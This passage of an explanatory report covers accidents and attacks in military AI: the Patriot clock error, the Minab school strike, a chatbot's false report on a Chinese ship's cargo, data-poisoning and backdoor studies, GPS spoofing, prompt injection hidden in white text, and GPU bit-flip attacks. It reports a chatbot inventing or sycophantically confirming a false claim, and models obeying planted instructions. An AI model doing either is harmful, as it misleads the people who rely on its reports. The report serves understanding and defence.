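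The Army had designed Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2 in Europe, where a battery would operate for a few hours in one place and then move to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in place for days and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5. The rounding error was already in the software, but the change in use made it deadly. This closely resembles distribution shift, although the software was not trained on data.

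### Who could have noticed the clock error?

Patriot had no built-in recorder. US commanders had portable ones but decided not to use them, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them. On February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

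A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour, or 50% in 20 hours. The officials did not do this calculation. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They still wrote a correction, which they released on February 16. On February 21 they also sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. They didn't specify a number of hours, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

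Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. A message telling crews to restart every eight hours would probably have been enough. The actual warning gave no number of hours, so the crew at Dhahran had little reason to think it applied to them. Their screen couldn't show the Scud because the computer was looking for it in the wrong place. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack, because wartime transport took time to arrange.

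An office in Alabama had known about the error for two weeks, but the drift it caused was fairly harmless unless a battery had been running for a long time. The office knew how fast the gate was drifting, and the crew knew how long their battery had been running. The error still counts as undetected here because neither group had both pieces of information.

### Minab, 2026: a note in another system

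On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, southern Iran. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls this the deadliest reported strike of the war.

Reported death tolls for the Minab school strike differ. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, gives 168 civilians killed. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays CNN's reporting and gives more than 170 people killed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimated 120 children killed. These numbers may be compatible, because the last one counts only children.

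The error seems to have begun with an old database entry that did not show the site as a school. A US intelligence analyst reportedly caught the problem in 2019 and wrote a note identifying the building, but the note was in a tool that was not connected to the one staff used for targeting. The Decoder, relaying a *Los Angeles Times* report, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures that investigators found.

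The entry was therefore still wrong when the war began, about seven years later. Planners put the site on a target list, and nobody compared the old data with recent satellite images. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials as saying warnings were not acted on. If the reports are right, some of the people involved had reason to stop and check even without the note.

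The analyst did notice, but probably had no way of knowing that the note would never reach a targeting officer. The case closely resembles the invented one of the night-shift analyst's log. Officers preparing the strike could have found the note only by searching a second system for a site they had no particular reason to doubt. Checking a recent satellite image would have been easier, but it would have taken someone a few minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day.

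### Did AI cause the Minab strike?

In September 2026, senior Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data at Minab. They asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to investigate. IANS adds that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures. Newsweek also lists over-reliance on AI among the causes officials have given reporters.

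Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

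Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Software can work as intended and still pass on an outdated entry, so Palantir and the senators could both be right. Without the AI, human planners working from the same database would have read the same wrong entry, and they might well have put the school on their list too. If so, the old data is enough to explain the strike.

But planners without AI could hardly have prepared 1,000 targets for a single day. With a shorter list, they might have left the site until the second week, or someone might have had an afternoon to look at a recent image. Even if no model made an error about the school, AI would then have contributed by removing the time people usually have to catch such mistakes.

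There is also an argument for more AI. A program that could search every intelligence system might have found the 2019 note in seconds, and The Decoder notes that AI is supposed to close this kind of gap. That seems plausible, as long as the program has access to the old tool and reports the note correctly. It could leave the final decision to a person and still be useful, provided it showed the word "school" to someone who had time to read it.

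Fairly ordinary records could settle the matter. They would show whether a person or a program first proposed the site, whether a model moved it up the list, when somebody last opened the entry, and how long the reviewer spent on it. For now, the evidence for stale data and a missed note is much stronger than that for any particular mistake by an AI model.

The Pentagon has the best access to these records. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on July 13, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters. A few days later, CNN reported that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, 2026, according to Newsweek.

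Some findings have come out through the press instead. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cites officials involved in the internal investigation, who said the US knew within hours that its own forces were responsible. PressTV has an obvious interest in the story, but its description of preventable failures is consistent with American newspaper reports, and the US government has had more than nine months to publish a different account.

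### The Chinese ship, 2026: a report in the usual format

Nobody died in the third case, and outsiders know about it only because people talked to CNN. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

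The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) to reach its conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went out within the military.

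US armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, according to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the report had been written with the help of AI and was wrong about the cargo, and they called the operation off. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

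The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because the usual format made the claim look like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources. In a chat window, it would have looked like a chatbot's answer, and an officer might have asked where it came from. Commanders treated the claim as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

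Circulating a report widely adds little protection against errors if every reader sees the same finished text. Suppose ten officers read a false report and each has a one in two chance of catching the error. If they check it independently, against separate evidence, the chance that all ten miss it is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. But if they can catch the error only by opening the original manifest, and none of them does, all ten will miss it.

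The analyst was in the best position to notice the error because they had started with intelligence about the manifest. The accounts don't explain why the analyst missed it. Perhaps the chatbot's use of secret sources made its answer seem better informed than the analyst was. The officials who caught the error had a strong reason to check, since boarding a Chinese ship could have led to a conflict with China. A false report about a warehouse might never have been checked again. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, and that the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

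### Did the chatbot or the analyst get the cargo wrong?

Most accounts say that the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that an analyst misidentified it, but the text below, from the news agency AFP, attributes the mistake to the chatbot. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says that a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, whereas in the other accounts the analyst wrote the report and officials made the discovery. These differences probably come from hurried summaries of one CNN story, so they are weak evidence that the facts are disputed.

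"The chatbot got it wrong" could describe several different accidents. The model may have invented a cargo that was not in the intelligence. It may have misread a real item, such as a pump or a metal tube with both civilian and nuclear uses. Or the analyst may have asked whether the cargo could be for nuclear weapons, and the model simply agreed. This last tendency is known as sycophancy. A Princeton paper described by Defense One found that the way chatbots talk to users can give them false confidence and reinforce what they already believe. A better model might fix the first two problems, but the third also depends on how the analyst phrased the question.

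All four of CNN's sources are anonymous. Two described the preparations to board and two described the aircraft, with one source describing both. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that person's judgement of how China would have responded, and the ship might have been boarded without a shot being fired. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told Ornedo (2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning.

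Ornedo also writes that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built by the government. If the analyst's conversation with it survives, an inspector general could compare the question, the documents and the answer, and would probably know within an hour which of these accidents had happened.

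## How does data poisoning plant an error, and how likely is it in a military system?

The invented missile-launcher model learned a false rule about shadows from a coincidence in its training photographs. An enemy who can influence the training data can create a similar pattern on purpose, and the model will learn it the same way.

### How a few bad examples change a model

Suppose an enemy agent works for the contractor that labels photographs for the truck detector. The agent edits the photographs to add a yellow stripe to the roofs of 300 military trucks, then labels those trucks as civilian. Whenever the detector classifies one of them as military during training, the training process adjusts it towards the false label.

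The detector can come to match the false labels in two ways. It could become more likely to call any truck civilian, but that would make it wrong about the thousands of military trucks that other staff labelled correctly, and training on those pictures would counteract the change. Or it could treat a yellow stripe as the sign of a civilian truck. No correctly labelled military truck has a stripe, so none of those pictures counteracts this rule, and it gets stronger with repetition.

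According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey of attack methods by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, deep neural networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples without getting much worse at ordinary ones.

The stripe is a backdoor, but an attacker may want something else. Researchers usually sort poisoning by its aim.

| Aim | What the poisoned truck detector does | What the army's test shows |
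|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy in general | Mislabels vehicles of every kind | Accuracy falls from 98% to, say, 85% |
| Cause errors on particular inputs | Misses one model of launcher truck | The average barely moves, but a separate count for that truck would reveal the problem |
| Plant a backdoor | Misses any truck with a yellow stripe on its roof | Nothing unusual, unless the test photographs include striped trucks |

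Poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy is the easiest to notice, and it might mainly delay the project while engineers look for the fault. Errors on particular inputs are harder to find. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes an attack that makes a model unreliable for one group of people without changing its overall score. The result would look much like the accidental blind spot for covered farm trucks.

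### Wrong labels and correct labels

The agent in the example gave 300 pictures the wrong labels. Anyone who knows what a military truck looks like could see the mistake by opening one of them, but with 200,000 pictures to check, perhaps nobody would.

In correct-label poisoning, the attacker alters the picture but not its label. A model turns each picture into a long list of numbers before it decides what the picture shows, and small changes to the pixels can move that list towards the one for a different object. A person looking at an altered picture of a truck still sees an ordinary truck with the right label. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, calls this the more realistic scenario because the attacker needs access only to the pictures. The changes are difficult to make because they must be too small for people to see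 but large enough to affect the model.

An enemy might be able to poison training data without touching a file. Liezenga and colleagues mention that an adversary could attach patches to vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to photograph. Suppose an enemy paints yellow stripes on its civilian trucks for a year while foreign drones are collecting training pictures. The pictures will be genuine and correctly labelled, but the detector may learn that striped trucks are civilian. If the enemy then paints stripes on its military trucks when war comes, the detector may classify them as civilian too. This is partly poisoning and partly a decoy, and checking who had access to the data would not reveal it.

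### Two properties of a successful backdoor

A backdoor has to work when its trigger is present and leave the model behaving normally otherwise. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measure both in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They also check that a phrase resembling the trigger does not set off the backdoor. If any yellow mark made the detector miss a truck, a yellow tarpaulin would soon reveal the attack.

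A backdoor stays hidden because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Suppose the poison lowers the truck detector's accuracy on ordinary vehicles from 98% to 97.9%. In a test on 10,000 vehicles, the detector would make about 210 mistakes instead of 200. The number of mistakes would vary by about 14 from one test to the next by chance alone (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), so testers would have no reason to suspect anything.

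### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied how much poisoned text an attacker needs to corrupt a language model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. That would make large models much harder to poison, because they train on much more text.

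The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable numbers. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the finished model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

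The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of that text, as previously assumed, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

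The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. They trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. How well the trigger worked depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the number of clean ones. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a chatbot in service, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. A different backdoor, which switched a model's answers from English to German, slowly weakened when they kept training the model on clean text. Gibberish is also simple to teach. A backdoor that made a model play down reports of troop movements near one border might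 need many more examples, and it would be much more useful to an enemy.

### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

Poisoning worked much less well in the closest public test of a military detector. Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small square patch to between 20% and 40% of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and tested whether the patch made them label other vehicles as military trucks.

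The table gives the range of results over nine patch sizes. The last column is the F1 score on clean images, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | Share of training images poisoned | How often the attack worked | Score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75 |
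| YOLOv10 | None | – | 95 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77 |

This backdoor fails both tests of a good one. At its best, the patch worked only about half the time, and by then the detector was so poor on ordinary images that any test with correct labels would have revealed the problem. The patch may not have caused most of the errors. In many cases, the detectors mislabelled clean images as military trucks about as often as patched ones, which suggests that they had simply learned from many wrong labels.

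For the truck detector with 200,000 training photographs, a 30% share would mean 60,000 poisoned pictures. An agent on the labelling staff could hardly poison that many unnoticed. But the TNO collection was so small that 30% of it is fewer than 440 images. If detectors behave like the language models in the 250-document study, a few hundred poisoned pictures might be enough in a large collection too. The original study of this attack also poisoned 30% of the data, in two larger collections of everyday photographs, and the attack worked 49% and 76% of the time. Those results don't show whether a much smaller share would have worked.

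Liezenga and colleagues caution that most of their pictures show vehicles from the ground, whereas many military detectors use images taken from the air. They also added the patches digitally, and a printed patch on a muddy tank may not have the same effect.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding plenty of good data to poisoned data makes the poison's effect stronger, so an army cannot assume that this will dilute it.

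In one experiment, researchers trained a simple program to read handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 training pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The program then read 9.8% of patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although the researchers had never poisoned those digits. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the program read at most 0.3% of the digits as 7.

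In the poisoned pictures, every digit from 0 to 4 had a patch and the label 7, so either the shape of the digit or the patch could explain the label. The clean pictures helped because they showed the same shapes with other labels, which left only the patch as an explanation. When the researchers added more pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, the figure fell to 6.2%. The patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the extra data, so the clean pictures extended an existing backdoor to new digits.

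Clarke and colleagues told one copy of a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a second copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. They then repeated the training with 100,000 ordinary number lists added, which an unaltered copy had written for other users. After this training, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

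The researchers offer a simple formula for the share L of the unwanted behaviour that the model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q·n<sub>c</sub>))

Here n<sub>p</sub> is the number of poisoned examples, n<sub>c</sub> the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task (continuing a list) and to the trigger (the name). The name is a small part of the prompt, so c is much larger than a. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives these results:

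| Clean examples added | L if they closely resemble the poisoned ones (q = 1) | L if they are unrelated (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

The formula also gives only 3% for 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones. In the experiment, that many produced German answers at most 4% of the time. But Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the close match is weak evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why another small model learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones.

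These experiments used small models and artificial data, and in some earlier experiments by other researchers, clean data did weaken the poison. The practical worry is that inspection could miss a backdoor. Suppose an army receives photographs from a contractor, trains a trial model on them, finds nothing wrong, and then merges them with its own clean photographs of similar trucks. The army would have tested the contractor's data under the conditions in which a backdoor was least likely to appear.

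### Four ways in

An attacker has to get the bad examples into the training data, and the easiest way in may be through a public dataset. Liezenga and colleagues write that developing military detectors without public datasets or ready-made models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. They also assume that nobody looks through every image in a large public collection. Hershkovitz reports that researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich showed in 2023 that an outsider could take control of 0.01% of some large image collections for about $60. Such collections are often lists of web addresses, some of which had expired and were for sale.

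Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could also infiltrate the contractors who label data, but that few researchers have studied how practical this is. A saboteur's wrong labels might be hard to distinguish from careless ones. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Most of the people who gave them were probably in a hurry. Military contractors should do better, but a supervisor who finds a few hundred wrong labels will still tend to assume the labelers were tired before suspecting sabotage.

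An army can also use a model that somebody else has poisoned. Engineers often download a general model and fine-tune it on their own data, and a backdoor in the original may survive this process. They usually can't inspect the original's training data because they never receive it. Hershkovitz gives the example of PoisonGPT, an altered language model offered under a name that resembled a legitimate one.

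The last route is through the documents that many chatbots search before they answer. An enemy who plants a false document among them can change the answer. Strictly speaking, this isn't data poisoning, because the document doesn't change the numbers the model learned in training, though Hershkovitz counts it as poisoning. Engineers can fix the error by deleting the document, whereas after deleting a poisoned photograph they must also retrain the model.

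Some people are already adding false material to public sources. Investigators have found more than 1,900 links to Pravda, a Russian-linked network of false news sites, across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, according to Hershkovitz. Language models train on Wikipedia and chatbots look things up in it, so this propaganda may end up in models. That is quite different from a backdoor in a targeting system.

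### Has anyone poisoned a military system?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning the training data of a military AI system in service. Hershkovitz writes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but all four of the memorandum's main cases are civilian. One is the Pravda network, and another is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations in 2016 and was soon repeating the racist messages people sent it. The other two are research demonstrations, one on public datasets and one on a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin.

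The memorandum also says that investigators have traced several recent incidents to state-aligned companies and hackers, but the sources it cites for this are mostly academic papers about how such attacks could work. Elsewhere, it calls attacks on the training of language models "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs".

In 2024, Jennifer Swanson, then the US Army's software acquisition chief, told a conference, "I don't think our data is poisoned now", but also asked how anyone would know (Breaking Defense, *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*). The Army had asked perhaps a hundred companies about running AI securely, and few had answers.

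The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that military systems contain no backdoors. A good backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and most potential triggers would appear only in a war that hasn't happened. An army that found a backdoor would probably keep quiet, both to avoid embarrassment and to stop the enemy from learning that the backdoor had failed.

### How likely is it?

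Liezenga and colleagues and Hershkovitz seem to disagree about the danger mostly because they have different systems in mind. Liezenga and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an enemy to make invisible changes to military images, because strict security protects the data and the cameras. They find a visible patch on a tank or a building more plausible, since the enemy can put it there without breaking into anything. This attack still requires the enemy to have altered the training images earlier, so their concern about public datasets and borrowed models is very important.

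Hershkovitz is more concerned with shared public sources, which an enemy can corrupt without getting near a military network. That concern seems right for a language model that an agency has adapted from a public one. It is less convincing for a detector that an army has trained only on its own photographs, labelled by its own security-cleared staff. Swanson expected the military to fix its chatbots by training them on verified data behind a firewall, and was more worried about the algorithms that soldiers would use in battle. Those may be harder to poison, but a mistake by one could kill someone within minutes.

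Someone who pictures a single agent with one dataset will worry less about poisoning than someone who pictures an intelligence service with a ten-year budget, and rough arithmetic shows why both views can be reasonable. Suppose an attacker must get bad examples into a dataset, have an army choose that dataset, have the backdoor survive later training, and have the trigger work in front of a real camera. If each step has a 50% chance, a single attempt succeeds about 6% of the time (1/2⁴), while 20 independent attempts have about a 72% chance of at least one success. These odds are invented, and real attempts would not be fully independent, because one good security practice could block many of them.

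### Would a state want to?

As a state relies more on data, its rivals have more reason to corrupt it. Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco argue in *The Data Is the Target* (2026) that the growth of AI analysis makes data corruption possible as a military strategy. They list the United States, Russia, China and Israel as countries adopting AI decision-support systems, and note reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. These examples show that there are many potential targets, but not that anyone has attacked them.

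*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' AI systems, and warns that American surveillance, targeting and logistics models are vulnerable to the same methods. The post is one writer's proposal and does not describe what the US government does. But since an American has proposed this publicly, Chinese and Russian officials have very likely heard similar proposals in private.

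The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* points out that armed forces and civilians share and reuse the same datasets, so poisoned data rarely stays in one military system. An attacker who corrupts a popular public dataset may damage software used by hospitals, allies or the attacker's own army. That risk could discourage a careful government more than a reckless one.

The attacker also has to plant a backdoor months or years before it is needed, and the target may replace the model in the meantime or retrain it until the backdoor fades. The attacker usually can't see the finished system, so they can't check whether the backdoor still works. A general who wanted to send a column of trucks past enemy drones would have to trust that the yellow stripes still worked or test them by sending one truck ahead.

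## How does hacking a finished system cause errors, and which accidents look the same?

An enemy who doesn't want to wait years to use a backdoor can interfere with a system that an army already uses. The model learned what its engineers intended, but the enemy changes its weights or the information it relies on, such as a stored record, a position signal or a document.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide to known attacks, assumes that engineers may keep fine-tuning a model on data from its daily use. If an intruder changes a hospital's recorded location in September and the army trains its next model on that month's records in October, the hack becomes data poisoning.

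A hacker can choose the moment and can sometimes see the effect at once, which a poisoner usually can't. But the army may have a clean copy, and engineers can restore yesterday's database or reload the model in minutes if they know something has changed. Often the only sign is a wrong output, which an ordinary accident could also have produced.

### An altered record and an outdated one

Suppose a database lists a school as a barracks. The army may have moved out without anyone updating the entry, as seems to have happened at Minab, or an intruder may have changed "school" to "barracks". In either case, the targeting tool ranks the building the same way and the analyst sees the same word on the screen.

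A log of edits would show that nobody has touched the outdated entry for years and that somebody changed the other one recently. A recent edit doesn't prove an attack, though, because clerks make mistakes too. A clerk who types a latitude of 31.21 degrees instead of 31.12 shifts the building's recorded location by about 10 kilometres.

There appears to be no public case of an intruder altering a military target record, but a civilian case shows that it can be unclear even years later whether an error came from hacking or accident. In February 2021, an operator at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 parts per million to 11,100, and quickly changed it back. The county sheriff announced that a hacker had done it. Two years later, the city's former manager said that an employee had probably made a mistake, and the FBI said it had been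 unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Typing "11" in front of the old setting gives exactly the new one, which is consistent with a typing mistake but could be a coincidence.

### A false position signal and a broken receiver

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond timing error makes a satellite seem that much too near or too far. A spoofer transmits imitation signals with slightly wrong timing, and the receiver calculates a false position from signals that appear genuine. Jamming is easier to notice because it only covers the real signals with noise.

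If a drone's recorded position is off by 300 metres, the truck detector can still label every truck correctly. The targeting tool then looks up the wrong address, which leads to a strike on the wrong building. Testing the detector would not reveal the cause.

Two incidents at sea show how similar an attack and an accident can look. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas spoofed the GPS of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with its captain's agreement. No alarm sounded. The chart wrongly showed the yacht drifting off its line, and the crew's correction steered it off its real course.

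In 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, and the antenna cable of its GPS receiver soon came loose. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading, but it looked normal apart from a small code on its display. The officers trusted it for about 34 hours, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where they thought it was.

A second GPS receiver with its own antenna would have exposed the Royal Majesty's loose cable, but a spoofer could have fooled both receivers on the yacht. Detecting spoofing takes evidence from outside GPS, such as radar or a view of the coast. Spoofing has become much more common near wars. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and maritime analysts suspected GPS interference.

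### Planted text and an honest misreading

A language model receives its user's instructions and the document it is supposed to read as a single run of text. Engineers train it to follow only the user's instructions, but it sometimes follows instructions in the document too. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this a prompt injection.

Suppose an intelligence officer asks a model to summarise an intercepted maintenance report on nine missile launchers. The enemy has added an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI to describe the launchers as out of service. The model follows it and writes that the launchers can't fire. The model could also produce the same summary without any planted text, if it misread a sentence about two broken launchers as applying to all nine.

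The enemy could instead have planted a false report to fool both people and machines. A careful human reader might recognize that report as false, but would not see the white letters.

People already plant hidden instructions for much smaller stakes. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found them in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Some of the instructions told AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. The finding is evidence that people will plant such text when they have something to gain, but not that the text worked. An editor who received a glowing review of one of these papers could not have told from the review alone whether the model had followed the hidden instruction or overrated a weak paper by mistake.

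In 2026, a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. A line planted in a document could have caused the same mistake, though nobody has publicly suggested that this happened. Planted text usually survives in the original document, so someone who checks the file for hidden text can find it.

### What one flipped bit does to a model

While a model runs, its numbers sit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI calculations. Many models store each number as 16 bits, each a 0 or a 1. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and ten give the fraction, which sets its exact value. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

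An attacker can cause such a flip without accessing the number itself. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows so rapidly that charge leaks from the row beside them and flips one of its bits.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this to the memory of a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They attacked five well-known image-recognition models, making 50 attempts for each flip they tested. The table shows the worst result for one model, ResNet50, and how the same flip would change a stored value of 0.125.

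| Bit that flips from 0 to 1 | 0.125 becomes | Accuracy of ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 80.26% |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.1251 | 80.24% |
| A higher bit of the fraction | 0.1328 | 80.24% |
| Top bit of the exponent | 8,192 | 0.02–0.08% |

The models sort pictures into 1,000 categories, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.1%. A truck detector with this damage would be useless, and its users would notice within minutes. An enemy who wanted the error to stay hidden would have to choose much more carefully which bits to flip. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which flipped bits gave a model a backdoor.

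The experiment also depended on the card's error correction being off and the attacker being able to run programs on the same card as the victim. Such shared access is realistic in a commercial data centre that rents one card to several customers. It is much less so for a targeting system on the army's own machines, unless those machines also run software from outside companies.

### Flips that nobody intended

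Faulty hardware can corrupt the same numbers. When a chip calculates or stores a wrong value without warning, engineers call it silent data corruption. Meta (2025), which owns Facebook, reports about one such fault per thousand devices in its data centres and attributes many of them to defects in the silicon. The older problem of stray radiation flipping bits affected about one device in a million. At Meta's rate, an army with 50 AI chips would have about a 5% chance of having at least one faulty chip (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

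A faulty chip can be hard to find because it may go wrong only with certain values, at certain temperatures or after months of use. Meta tests every machine every 45 to 60 days, and also runs shorter tests that reach every machine within days. An army command post with a few computers has fewer machines to compare, and may have no spare to use while one is being tested.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that such faults also disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and that Meta counted six cases in a 54-day training run. These figures include only the faults that engineers caught, so a fault that slightly distorts a model without disrupting its training would not be counted.

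Many hardware faults have no effect on the output. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits while language models were running and sorted the results into three groups: the output stayed the same, the program crashed, or the output changed without a warning. They counted any changed word or part of a word as silent corruption, so a harmless rewording counts as much as a wrong coordinate. They also note that the risk is higher in satellites, where there is more radiation.

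A single flipped bit is weak evidence of whether an accident or an attack caused an error. Chai and colleagues write that faults from radiation or unstable voltage mostly flip a single bit, which is also what Rowhammer usually does. But in a very large simulation of faults inside a GPU, described in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), single-bit flips were a minority, and the errors followed regular patterns. The findings probably differ because a fault in a calculating circuit can spoil several bits of a result at once. A regular pattern of damage would therefore suggest a faulty circuit.

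### When error correction fails

After the 2025 attack, Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction, which makes the card store a few extra bits with every 16 bytes of data. The card can then repair one flipped bit, or detect two but not repair them. If three flip, it may "repair" the data to a wrong value and report nothing.

Error correction was enough protection while attackers could cause only a few bit flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to cause up to 23,500 times as many. With error correction off, they tested parts of the memory of four types of Nvidia card and found 387 places where two bits flipped too close together for error correction to repair, and two places where three did. Then they switched error correction on in an A6000 and caused an unrepairable error about once an hour, crashing the card each time. They also showed that an ordinary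 user's program could gain full control of the computer. An intruder with that much control could edit the target database directly instead of flipping bits in a model.

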